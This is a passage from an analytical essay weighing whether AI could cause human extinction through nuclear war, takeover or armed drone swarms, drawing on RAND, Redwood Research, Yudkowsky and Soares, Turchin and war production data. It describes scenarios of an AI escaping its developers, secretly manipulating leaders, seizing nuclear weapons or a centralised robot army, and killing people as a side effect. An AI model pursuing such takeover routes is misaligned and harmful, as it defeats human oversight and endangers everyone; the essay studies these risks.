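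Singer objects that no government will put a model in that position. Some of the reasons are technical. An enemy could manipulate the data going into the system, and there is no record of past nuclear wars to train it on. Singer also cites American and Chinese commitments to human control, but puts less weight on them because governments can change or ignore laws.

The main reason is political. People who reach high office tend to trust their own judgement, and Singer doubts that they would defer to a machine even over a Supreme Court nomination. An elected leader who proposed letting AI decide on nuclear war would probably lose office before arranging it. Autocrats are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorise a launch.

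Singer adds that militaries want AI for non-nuclear work. In the 2026 war between Iran and the United States, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and AI helped them sort through a huge number of possible moving targets. Singer argues that nuclear forces have little need for such help because their targets are mostly large, easy to find and chosen long ago. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

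### The threats Singer thinks people neglect

The essay is less reassuring than its title suggests. Singer believes that AI is already making *people* more likely to start a nuclear war, and describes three ways this could happen.

One is the arms race. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against America's 3,700, but Singer thinks no leader would tolerate being that far behind in AI. Governments fear that a rival who pulls ahead may stay ahead for good, and they are unsure which uses of AI will matter most, so they spend more and feel less safe.

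Miscalculation is another risk. Chinese wargames have practised using AI to distort what the other side's systems perceive, and deepfakes have already fooled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Singer worries even more about overconfidence. Before the First World War, many people believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. That belief helped push Europe into a war in which those technologies turned out to favour the defender. Similar claims about AI are common now, and they are harder to check because spies can't measure how well a rival's AI would perform in battle the way they can count ships and missiles. The first real test may come when two opposing systems meet in a crisis.

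The last is speed. Boost-glide missiles, such as Russia's Avangard, use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later. Singer says this could cut the time to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed some of their most dangerous options in the first few days and then had time to drop them. Singer would rather governments regulate these missiles than make "purely symbolic" promises to keep AI out of launch decisions.

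All of this is close to what Maas and colleagues had argued. Of their six routes from AI to nuclear war, Singer rejects only automated decision-making, and they had already found that few governments want it. The essay is a good argument against one popular picture of the danger and against funding so much research on it, but it is not an argument that *p* is low, and it does not discuss whether a nuclear war would cause extinction.

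### Will leaders keep to present practice?

Even the narrower claim assumes that leaders will keep behaving as they do now. One commenter on the essay agreed that AI is unlikely to decide on a first strike any time soon, but doubted that a leader with access to the best adviser in history would refuse to consult it. Singer is probably right that leaders would not blindly follow advice against their own judgement, but advice can shape that judgement long before anyone notices a conflict. A leader with ten minutes to decide will also find it hard to overrule an adviser that is usually right.

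The reader also raised Perimeter, the semi-automatic Soviet launch system, as a precedent for automating a second strike. I think this is the better objection, because Singer's political argument is about leaders who expect to be alive to decide, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter in case its leaders were dead. Proud leaders might well refuse to share the decision with a machine but still want one to retaliate if they were killed.

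The haystack image also leaves out the fact that submarines and mobile launchers move. In the war with Iran, American drones loitered over the country searching for hidden missiles, and a nuclear power watching might wonder whether its own could be found. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the mere impression that AI can locate nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence. A military could cause that fear with AI it had bought only for conventional war.

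The Chinese procurement study is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a military would be unlikely to reveal its most secret nuclear projects in published requests. Singer's argument concerns only what leaders would willingly hand over. It doesn't rule out an AI breaking into a nuclear network and taking control, which the RAND team considered a serious risk.

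## The view that an AI in control would have time to kill everyone

RAND judged each danger by whether an AI could use it to kill everyone. Some researchers reply that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and that its choice of weapon would then hardly matter. They see loss of control as the decisive event because nobody could organise a defence afterwards, so the AI could use a slow method or try another if the first failed.

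On this view, surviving the first attack matters much less than it does in a nuclear war. Survivors of a nuclear war can start to rebuild once the fighting stops and the climate recovers. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* describes a superintelligence that would keep pushing the world towards whatever state it preferred and overcome any obstacles. If that state included no people, those who lived through the takeover would die later.

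### The Observatory's reply to RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory made this argument in its 2025 response to the RAND report. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 people in the country. The Observatory adds that an AI might meet even less resistance if it could manipulate people's beliefs through news and social media. It could also steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do what it could not do itself.

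The Rotterdam figure understates the force involved, because a German army was already in the country and could have bombed more cities. An AI would need to pose a comparable threat. Still, taking over a country involves far less killing than RAND's test required.

Extinction could come after an AI had taken control. In the discussion that followed the Observatory's reply, a defender of the argument pointed out that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons on a false pretext. Past genocides show how little technology this takes. The AI would also have no need to hurry, since it might keep control for billions of years. It might not even need to kill anyone, because if it could prevent every birth, the last person would die within about 120 years.

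History supports only part of this. People carried out those genocides, and most of the killers survived. If an AI ordered half of humanity to kill the other half, four billion people would remain. The AI would eventually need a method that worked without human help.

Another reader objected that loss of control does not make it any easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, and that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND was studying only extinction. The objection is fair in that the argument shifts from how everyone would die to whether people would lose control, and the Observatory, which admits that its scenario is speculative, does little to show whether they would. But loss of control would also affect RAND's own findings, because an AI in control could stop communities from isolating themselves during a pandemic, just as it could stop the survivors of a war from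 sharing food and seed.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by other RAND researchers (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), treats loss of control of AI as an emergency that governments should prepare for.

### Dying as a side effect

According to the indifference argument, people could die even if an AI in control had no wish to kill anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known recent version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summarised it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

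The argument starts from the difficulty of giving an AI exactly the goals its makers intend. Whatever goals it ends up with, more energy, materials and computing power would probably help it achieve them, so it would keep building. Eventually, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), it would divert resources that people need or do something else incompatible with human life. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* gives examples such as covering the Earth with factories and data centres and scorching it with their waste heat, or cooling it close to absolute zero to make computing more efficient.

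Growth in energy use alone could make the planet uninhabitable, according to a rough calculation. Civilisation uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI's industry started at today's level, ran on fusion or some other source that adds new heat, and doubled its energy use every ten years. After about 125 years it would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, and the average surface temperature would have risen by roughly 50°C. If it doubled every year, which no economy has come close to doing, this would take less than 13 years.

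Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with a story about an AI called Sable. In The Spectator's summary, Sable escapes from its developers, gathers human followers, funds organised crime and has a robotics and bioweapons laboratory built in a remote barn. Later it builds tiny factories and fusion generators that copy themselves every hour. Solar cells darken the sky, crops fail, and the oceans boil. Anyone still alive dies because the planet is too hot for anything except machines.

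They do not offer this as a prediction. In their online *Resources for Part II* of the book, they write that each added detail makes a story less likely, but that when many routes lead to an outcome, the outcome can be easier to predict than the route. On another page, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they rest their case mainly on the general arguments in the first part of the book.

That is reasonable, since a beginner playing a chess champion can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them. It also makes the case harder to test than RAND's scenarios, because a flaw in the Sable story refutes only that story, and the general claim has to rest on its premises.

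### Why such an AI might avoid nuclear war

An AI that depended on human industry would have good reasons to avoid nuclear war. The warheads would destroy power stations, data centres and chip factories, and kill many of the people who run them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that survivors of the first attack would also have time to retaliate, and could disable a few data centres with airstrikes, sabotage or power cuts.

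In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will depend on people. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Lee, a technology journalist, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what those workers know is not written down.

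A dependent AI would therefore do better to work through people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that it might secretly influence world leaders and public opinion, pay individuals and companies to do tasks, or hack critical infrastructure. It might also make a deal with people, though the deal would probably last only until the AI could take over. While it still depended on people, it would have reason to prevent a nuclear war, so an AI capable enough to plan a takeover might try to stop the kind of unintended war that a less capable system could help to start.

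Once the AI has its own mines, power stations, chip factories and repair machines, it no longer needs people. It still has little reason to bomb its own industry, and nuclear weapons become more useful to its opponents than to the AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground, as one possible way to fight an AI that had spread around the world. An AI that feared such an attack would want to take nuclear weapons away from humans, even if it didn't intend to use them.

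Nuclear war could still break out during the struggle for control. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says an AI might kill many people to improve its odds, and predicts that weaker AIs would kill a larger share of people because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. An AI with no interest in surviving would have even less reason to hold back.

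### Would it spare people?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) argues that a patient AI would keep people alive for the same reason that a sensible autocrat does not ruin taxpayers. Thompson assumes that the AI does not care about human welfare, cannot be punished and has no rivals to whom people could flee. The AI wants something people produce, such as zinc, and can either seize everything or take a share.

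If it seizes everything, it gains a large amount *S* once, but people then have little reason to produce, so it gains only a small amount *s* in each later period. If it taxes them, it gains a middling amount *T* every period. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value the AI places on a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. It does better by taxing if

**δ(S − s) ≥ S − T**

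With invented figures of 100 for *S*, 40 for *T* and 10 for *s*, the AI taxes people as long as *δ* is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be very patient, which would protect people under this argument. The Observatory's argument instead treats patience as the reason an AI in control would be so dangerous.

This protection holds only if the AI gains more by keeping people than by replacing them. Suppose it could get rid of them and use their land and energy for its own machines, so that *s* was 60 instead of 10. Taxing people would then bring in less than seizing everything, both now and later, and a more patient AI would have an even stronger reason to get rid of them.

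Thompson's model excludes this case by assuming that *T* is larger than *s*. The defence is that an AI's computing power might be better spent on harder problems, leaving people to produce zinc. This suggests that people would have useful work, but not that the work would be worth the resources needed to keep them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that people are useful for many things without being the best solution to most of them. According to student notes on the book from Bucknell University, they also argue that an AI would prefer automated infrastructure because people could switch it off. *We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, an essay in Live Science, raises the question of why an AI would get rid of people who already work all day to build its server farms and power supplies, which it would have no reason to do while it needed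 them.

Redwood Research's objection is stronger because it does not require people to be useful. Redwood accepts that an AI with all the power and no motive to spare people would probably kill them through industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for human survival could be enough for the AI to spare them. The preference might come from training, or the AI might spare people in exchange for something from others who cared about them, such as aliens it met later.

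Redwood Research puts the chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent. That motive might still fail to save them if the AI was very impatient, if rival AIs were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down, or if such a small priority never got attention. Allowing for these failures, Redwood Research estimates a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction. Adding deliberate killing brings the total chance of extinction to about 25 per cent, given a takeover, with about half of all people dying on average. Redwood Research describes its notes as low-effort and very speculative, and survival in these scenarios could mean living in a shelter while the oceans boiled.

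In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes put the chance that it would at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The small share of resources needed to spare people may also be misleading, because a billionth of the reachable universe is trivial to an AI that already has enough but a huge loss to one that always wants more. Nobody can yet measure what a superintelligence would care about, so this disagreement is hard to settle. Even so, one in four is a very high value for *q*, and it comes from a critic of the claim that everyone would die.

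### What has to be true

The case for extinction after a takeover depends heavily on how capable the AI is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual argument, in which people cannot specify an AI's goals precisely, the AI resists correction, and a superintelligence could anticipate and defeat any attempt to regain control. An AI only as clever as its opponents could not count on defeating them. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that numbers might make up for this, since human-level AIs could come to rival humanity in population and resources. But they would need enormous computing power, which people would own at the start.

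Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the emphasis on rogue AI is a mistake, because the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would provide, including easier access to dangerous technologies. If so, preventing loss of control would not be enough, because people could cause a catastrophe with an AI that obeyed them.

The AI would also have to keep control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which people could regain control, but only through extreme sacrifices, from those in which they never could. The AI has unlimited time only in the second kind of case. In the first, it has to kill everyone before people shut down its data centres or cut off its power, so RAND's doubts about killing everyone quickly apply again.

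Finally, its machines would have to maintain themselves. Cotra calls systems that could keep growing their own population if every human died "self-sufficient AI", and thinks AIs would have to be self-sufficient to cause full human extinction. Cotra thinks such systems will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that they will never exist, mainly because of the cost and reliability of robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, suggests that superintelligent systems could create a robot economy in months by converting car factories.

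Taking control might require much less. Cotra notes that once AIs needed only a few thousand people, a small number of coerced workers or willing collaborators might be enough to sustain a takeover. But the AI would have to keep those people alive until machines could replace them. If Lee is right about robots, an AI that took over in the 2030s could depend on a large human workforce for decades, which would give people many more chances to regain control.

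## Could armed machines reach everyone?

An AI that had already taken control could spend decades killing people. Armed machines in a war, or in a revolt against their owners, would have to work much faster, while people still ran the factories and could shoot back. The usual claim is that the machines would fail to kill everyone. The numbers for testing this claim come from an opponent of such weapons, the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to ban them.

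### The price of killing everyone

Maas and colleagues report Aguirre's cost estimate for small drones that kill one person each. Mass production might bring the price down to $100 per drone. If half of them succeed, each death takes two drones, and Aguirre doubles the cost again to cover delivery, for a total of $400 a death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. Maas and colleagues compare this with the price of a US Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads, about $48.5 million, and find drones somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. In the original post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre calls the two about equally cost-effective and points out that drones would be far cheaper to develop.

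At the same rates, killing 8.2 billion people, slightly fewer than are alive today, would take 16.4 billion drones and about $3.3 trillion.

That is an enormous sum, but only a little more than the world's governments spend on their armed forces in a year, and about 3 per cent of the world's annual output. The futurist Alexey Turchin sets a stricter limit in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), assuming that a superpower would pay at most $100 billion for a weapon of this kind. But he also thinks that mass production could cut the price of a drone to about $1.30, and at that price 16.4 billion of them would cost $21 billion before delivery. An optimistic assumption about the price of a drone can therefore remove the problem of cost, but the problem of the success rate is much harder to solve.

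### Thirty-three rounds

If each drone has an independent one-in-two chance of killing its target, killing one person takes two drones on average. But a single attack with two drones per person would still leave a quarter of humanity alive, or just over two billion people.

The figure of 16.4 billion is right only if the attacker works in rounds, sending one drone to each person, then finding all the survivors and sending one drone to each of them, and so on. About 8 million people would still be alive after ten rounds and about 8,000 after 20. Reaching the last person would take 33 rounds. Each drone's odds of killing its target would also have to be as good in the thirtieth round as in the first, when nobody expected an attack.

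This is the weakest assumption in the calculation if someone extends it from a city to all of humanity, which Aguirre did not do. The people who die in the first round are mostly those who are easy to reach, out in the streets of large cities. Anyone still alive after 20 rounds has probably survived for a reason, such as living somewhere remote, hiding well or having good defences, and the same advantage will protect them in the next round.

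Suppose, for illustration, that the success rate is 50 per cent until nine-tenths of humanity is dead, and then falls tenfold each time the number of survivors falls tenfold. Each tenfold reduction in survivors would then take nearly 15 billion drones. Reducing humanity to about 8,000 people would take six such reductions and 89 billion drones, costing almost $18 trillion in total. Those 8,000 could still eventually revive the species, if Vermeer is right that a few thousand people would be enough. If the success rate fell any faster, each reduction would cost more than the one before, and killing the last few thousand people could cost more than killing the first seven billion.

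### Production

Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain enough lethal drones to kill even a million people in the next decade or so. Their production figures are now badly out of date. They cited a 2019 estimate by the defence information company Janes that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following ten years. The civilian market was larger, at around 5 million consumer drones in 2020, and was forecast to reach 9.6 million in 2030.

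Ukraine alone now claims to have passed that forecast. In July 2026, President Zelensky put the country's output at 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A lower figure from November, 8–9 million, covers only FPV drones, the small kind that a pilot steers through an onboard camera (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). The defence ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

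Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, says Russian factories can make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, or nearly 5.5 million a year. *Запад напуган объемом выпуска российских FPV-дронов по 15 000 аппаратов в день*, on vg-news.ru, reports his claim and adds that making that many took a month in 2023. At the claimed rate, Russia could make a decade's worth of attack drones, by the Janes estimate, in about three hours, although Janes was presumably counting larger and more expensive aircraft. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, but even half of what they claim would far exceed the Janes estimate.

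China publishes no comparable figure for its military, but it probably has the greatest capacity, because Chinese companies make most of the world's consumer drones. Humanoid robots, the kind of killer robot seen in films, are far scarcer. Manufacturers worldwide shipped between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2025, mostly for research, display and factory trials. Armed four-legged robots also exist. According to *A+AI* (2024), a survey of threats from AI, China's military displayed a robot "dog" carrying a machine gun in May 2024, though it may not have been autonomous.

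Ukraine and Russia together claim to make about 15.5 million drones a year. At that rate, making 16.4 billion would take more than a thousand years. If their output doubled every year, it would take a little over ten years. Production is a real obstacle today, but it is shrinking faster than the other obstacles, so an argument that killer robots couldn't reach everyone may not hold for long if it depends on production limits.

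Forecasts of drone production can also be too high. Turchin's paper relied on a projection that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021. Maas and colleagues give a figure for 2020 that is less than a tenth of that.

At Aguirre's success rate of one death for every two drones, killing a million people would take only two million drones, which Ukraine now makes in about ten weeks. Maas and colleagues can therefore no longer base their doubts on supply. But the war also suggests that the success rate is far too high. If half of Ukraine's drones each killed someone, they would kill five million people a year, many times any serious estimate of the war's death toll. This is only a rough check, since many drones carry cameras or supplies, attack vehicles or intercept other drones, and human pilots fly most of them. Still, soldiers who expect drones are clearly much harder to kill than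 Aguirre's rate implies.

### Range, ammunition and repair

Most of these millions of drones cannot go far. Turchin gives the small battery-powered kind about ten minutes in the air and a range of one or two kilometres, so something else has to carry them close to their targets, and the carriers would cost more than the drones. Bulk is less of a problem. Aguirre thinks that enough drones to kill 100,000 people could fit in one shipping container, which implies 82,000 containers for everyone, a small load by the standards of world trade. But drones delivered to a port would still be far out of range of people in remote areas, such as herders in Mongolia.

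Drones can fly farther, but Russia and Ukraine make far fewer of the long-range kind. Ukraine estimates that Russia can make more than 36,000 Geran-type drones a year, which fly hundreds of kilometres to strike a city or a power station, according to *Росія планує різко збільшити виробництво ударних дронів* (2026). For each of these, Russia claims to make about 150 short-range ones. Ukraine has a similar imbalance. It launches a little over 300 long-range drones a day and wants to launch 1,000, according to Fratsyvir's *Zelensky calls for Ukraine to launch 1,000 drones at Russia daily* (2026). Even 1,000 a day would be 365,000 a year, while Ukraine's total drone output is in the millions. Long-range drones also tend to be large machines aimed at buildings and equipment, so they are poorly suited to hunting scattered individuals.

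This limit is easing more slowly than production is growing. Russia plans to expand a factory that makes carbon fibre for drone bodies, and an outside expert estimates that the extra fibre would be enough for 28,000 more long-range drones a year by 2029. That would be an increase of 78 per cent over several years, while the output of small drones has grown by much more than that during the war.

Very small machines might make it easier to reach everyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what could follow if AI greatly accelerated technology, says that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so somebody could build them quickly and in secret. Nobody can make such a weapon now. Maas and colleagues doubt that tiny drones could do much more than reconnaissance, because they have too little room for power,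 computing or a weapon. The drones would also have to travel from the hangar to their targets, and an insect-sized machine would have even more trouble crossing an ocean than a larger one.

Ammunition sets another limit. In Turchin's model, a drone that destroys itself can kill at most one person, so every death uses up a machine. A robot that fires a gun can kill again, but someone or something must keep bringing it ammunition. People have done that work in every war so far, but machines are starting to take it over. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says ground robots now handle a significant part of supply at the front, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сирський оцінив перевагу Сил оборони над Росією за напрямком FPV-дронів*. Those robots work over short distances, and people in depots and workshops support them.

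Machines that stayed in the field for months would also need repairs. Turchin notes that a smartphone can run for years if it is kept charged, but a drone has moving parts that wear out and break in bad weather. A drone that recharged from sunlight could keep going for a long time, but it might cover only 10 kilometres a day and so take several years to cross a continent. It probably could not cross an ocean, so Turchin expects people on very remote islands to have a chance.

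### Shelter, defences and the last survivors

Civilians who knew that drones were targeting them would try to avoid the next attack by staying indoors, blocking windows, moving at night or leaving the cities. RBC-Ukraine reports that Russian infantry used to advance in groups of 30 to 50, but that the number of drones has already changed how they attack.

People disagree about how long that would save them. Turchin thinks people could last only a few days in their basements before they had to come out for food and water. Proper bunkers might protect people for months, but they need outside air and would be attacked with other weapons in a war. Nuclear submarines could stay hidden for six months or more. By this estimate, billions of people would have no real protection, and only a few thousand would have very good protection. Turchin assumes it would take hundreds of drones per death to kill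 people in bunkers, ships and defended bases, but calculates that this would require only about a billion extra drones, a small addition to the total.

That sum covers only people whose location the attacker knows. Finding everyone else is probably the larger problem. Suppose that 8,000 people were left, spread evenly over the world's land. Each would have about 19,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Wales. Since people live in groups, most of those areas would be empty, but the attacker would still have to search them to be sure. Forests, caves and bad weather would hide people from cameras. *A+AI* cites the anthropologist Kevin Hunt on human resilience and calls it very doubtful that AI could make the species extinct by the end of the century.

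More time helps searchers because survivors must eat, and fields, livestock, fishing boats and cooking fires are all visible from the air. A group that hid successfully through one winter might give itself away by planting crops in the spring. A force that has to finish within weeks would therefore have the most trouble finding the last survivors.

Defenders would also shoot back. Russia's defence ministry reported destroying 670 drones in a single day in September 2026 (Kommersant, *Минобороны сообщило об уничтожении 670 беспилотников за сутки*, 2026). Ukraine counted 3,500 downed in May, and expected Russia to respond by doubling the share of faster, jet-powered drones in its attacks to half (Struck-Feshchenko, *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*, 2026). An attacker can also send more drones. Ukraine's military intelligence believes Russia hopes to exhaust Ukraine's air defences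 with an order for more than 100,000 drones this year (Katola, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, 2026).

Cost favours the attacker. Ukrainian interceptor drones, which fly into incoming ones, cost just under $2,000 each, according to a foundation that buys them. That is a good price for stopping a long-range drone but a terrible one for stopping a $100 drone. Turchin expects defences to lag behind for this reason, and because nobody builds defences against a weapon until it exists. But crude protection is cheap, and humanity could lose nearly every city and still survive if a few thousand people held out in several places.

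### What a revolt would need

No one can direct every drone in the world against all of humanity, although the discussion so far has assumed an attacker who can. At the start of a machine revolt, governments that are enemies of one another would control the weapons.

Russia and Ukraine, which have built the most small armed drones in this war, use them against each other. A fault that turned every Ukrainian drone on its owners would leave the Russian ones unaffected. Designs also vary within each country, and more widely across the world. By 2020, researchers at Bard College in New York had counted 171 types of military drone in 95 countries. Few of these machines are ready to launch, because armies use up small drones almost as fast as factories deliver them. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* describes a reserve of about 10,000 piston-engine strike drones, or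 a few months' production, but people would have to prepare and launch them.

Most also cannot revolt. A human pilot guides the typical FPV drone, which crashes or lands if the pilot stops. Militaries have strong reasons to make their weapons more autonomous. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that the supply of operators limits how many remote-controlled weapons a force can use, and that an enemy can jam the radio link, while an autonomous weapon avoids both problems. Each step towards autonomy would make a revolt less far-fetched, and the war is strongly encouraging armies to take it.

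Fleets could turn on people together by accident only if they shared something that could go wrong everywhere at once, such as a component, a software update or an AI model that several manufacturers had bought from the same supplier. Standardisation makes a shared flaw more likely. In July 2026 Manturov proposed common components and more autonomy for Russian drones, according to Kommersant's *Мантуров призвал оптимизировать траты на БПЛА-перехватчики* (2026). Russia also depends on China for critical parts, so a flaw in a widely used Chinese component could affect many countries' drones.

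Nearly all faults make a weapon useless. To turn a drone on the wrong people, a fault would have to change its choice of targets but leave it able to fly, navigate and recognise people. The fault would also have to appear in many countries at about the same time, before any of them noticed and grounded its fleet. Because it would not reload or recharge the drones, they would probably kill many people near military bases and front lines for a day or a week, then run out of ammunition or power.

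An intruder could choose the timing and the targets. Turchin worries that a hacker, or an AI more advanced than the drones, might seize a centralised robot army, and argues that this would not take a superintelligence. Once the army exists, the hostile program would only need to make each machine find a person, kill that person and repeat. This risk is a good reason not to connect an army's weapons to one central system. But such a short program leaves out the hard part, which is how to find people, and a single army would not be enough. The intruder would also have to break into the separate networks of rival militaries, which guard against one another, before the first attack put the rest on alert.

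Aguirre describes how autonomous weapons on both sides of a war could go wrong without a shared fault or an intruder. Commanders want their own weapons to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit predictability. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons flexible and fast, and when two such forces meet, they may react to each other in unforeseen ways and too quickly for anyone to intervene. This is more plausible than a revolt because it requires only competition. But the machines would be fighting each other and the opposing army, and nothing in the process would make them target people far from the war, such as fishermen in the South Pacific.

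Fleets of armed machines also depend on the people who build them. Russian defence plants are running at full capacity in three or four shifts, according to Lenta.ru's *Российский министр рассказал о выпуске миллионов беспилотников* (2026). Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, lists the need for a strong industrial base among the weaknesses of swarms. If the machines turned on the workers who make them, those workers would stop work or be killed. A revolt by today's machines would therefore destroy its own supply line early on, while most of humanity was still alive.

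### If the factories ran without people

That last obstacle would disappear if machines could run the whole supply chain. Turchin expects automation to make drones cheaper long before then, and imagines large factories that build much of the equipment for more factories. If output doubled every six months instead of every year, a little over five years of growth from today's level would be enough to make 16.4 billion drones.

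An attacker with such an industry could also replace its losses and search the same valley every spring, so it could keep hunting even as each remaining survivor took more resources to find. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list persistence and whether people keep their capacity to recover among the factors that determine how bad an AI catastrophe becomes. Fully automated supply would make an attack more persistent and let the machines keep reducing survivors' capacity to recover.

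People would have to lose control of that industry as well as the weapons. That would be the takeover described earlier, with drones as only one of the possible weapons. Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could do without human workers, and therefore about when a robot army could become an extinction threat in its own right.

### The case for taking swarms more seriously

In a 2020 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Zachary Kallenborn argued that governments should classify armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. One reason he gave is that a tank or a bomber can do only so much damage, but an attacker can keep adding drones to a swarm until it can kill more people than any threshold a government sets for mass destruction. Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. His other reason is that the software cannot reliably tell soldiers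 from civilians, and people are less able to supervise larger swarms.

Aguirre agrees with the classification but disagrees about the targeting. Aguirre thinks autonomous weapons are more likely to be used because they can choose among people far better than a nuclear or chemical weapon can. A government could target an ethnic group or a political movement without destroying buildings. If Aguirre is right, the greatest danger is probably genocide rather than extinction, because a government that buys a weapon for its selectivity does not want one that kills everybody.

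Neither argument shows that armed machines could cause human extinction. Kallenborn mentions thresholds in the thousands of deaths and says that the harm would depend heavily on defences, which might be as simple as hanging nets everywhere. Kallenborn's *Swarms of Mass Destruction* compares swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and perhaps small nuclear weapons. The restriction to non-contagious weapons is important because an infectious disease multiplies in each victim and travels with people who are trying to escape it, while a swarm gets smaller with every attack.

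Turchin and a co-author, David Denkenberger, come closer to the claim that swarms could threaten everyone. Maas and colleagues report their argument that enough drones could cause a global catastrophe, and that a mistaken command to an autonomous army could do similar damage, although the two thought widespread instability the likelier result. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI's power. Swarms would then be most dangerous in a limited period, when AI can guide a weapon to a person but cannot yet do anything more ambitious. Turchin's paper on drones sets four conditions for such a risk:

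- general AI arrives late, at least several years after AI that can guide small drones;
- a drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1;
- defences lag behind the weapons;
- the great powers adopt swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians, as they once did with nuclear missiles.

By late 2026 these conditions look less likely to all hold at once than they did in 2018. General AI has advanced very quickly, while working military drones still cost far more than $10. Defences are behind in some respects but improve every few months. The fourth condition is the most worrying, because Russia and Ukraine now routinely launch mass drone attacks deep inside each other's territory, and others are copying them. Even so, building a force to cover the planet would be a far larger undertaking than attacking an enemy's cities and refineries.

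Turchin puts the chance of extinction through drone swarms at about 1 per cent but gives no time period. The figure seems to cover the whole chain of events, from a delay in general AI to an accidental order to attack everyone, so it corresponds to *p* times *q* in the two-factor formula rather than to *q* alone. It is a judgement rather than a calculation, and the slow fall in drone prices is a reason to lower it.

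Turchin is more concerned about a world war in which each type of weapon kills people the others would miss. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, diseases might spread to remote places, and drones could hunt people who were dispersed or lightly protected. Humanity could survive if drone swarms alone killed nine people in ten, but it might not survive all three weapons together. This is a fair objection to assessing killer robots on their own, but it also makes them a secondary cause of extinction, dependent on a war that was already killing most people by other means.

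Aguirre likewise worries most that autonomous weapons could start or widen such a war. Aguirre cites estimates of a 0.5 to 20 per cent chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and expects a large one to kill between one and seven billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by only a tenth of its present value, they would add between 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths, even if no drone ever reached the victims.

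## Could AI get past the safeguards on nuclear launch?

The claim that AI is most dangerous near nuclear weapons depends on AI being able to cause a launch. It might influence the people authorized to order one, in which case the missiles would launch even if every safeguard worked. Or it might cause a launch that none of them had ordered, but to do this it would have to get past barriers that nuclear states have built over decades against faulty computers, rogue officers and spies.

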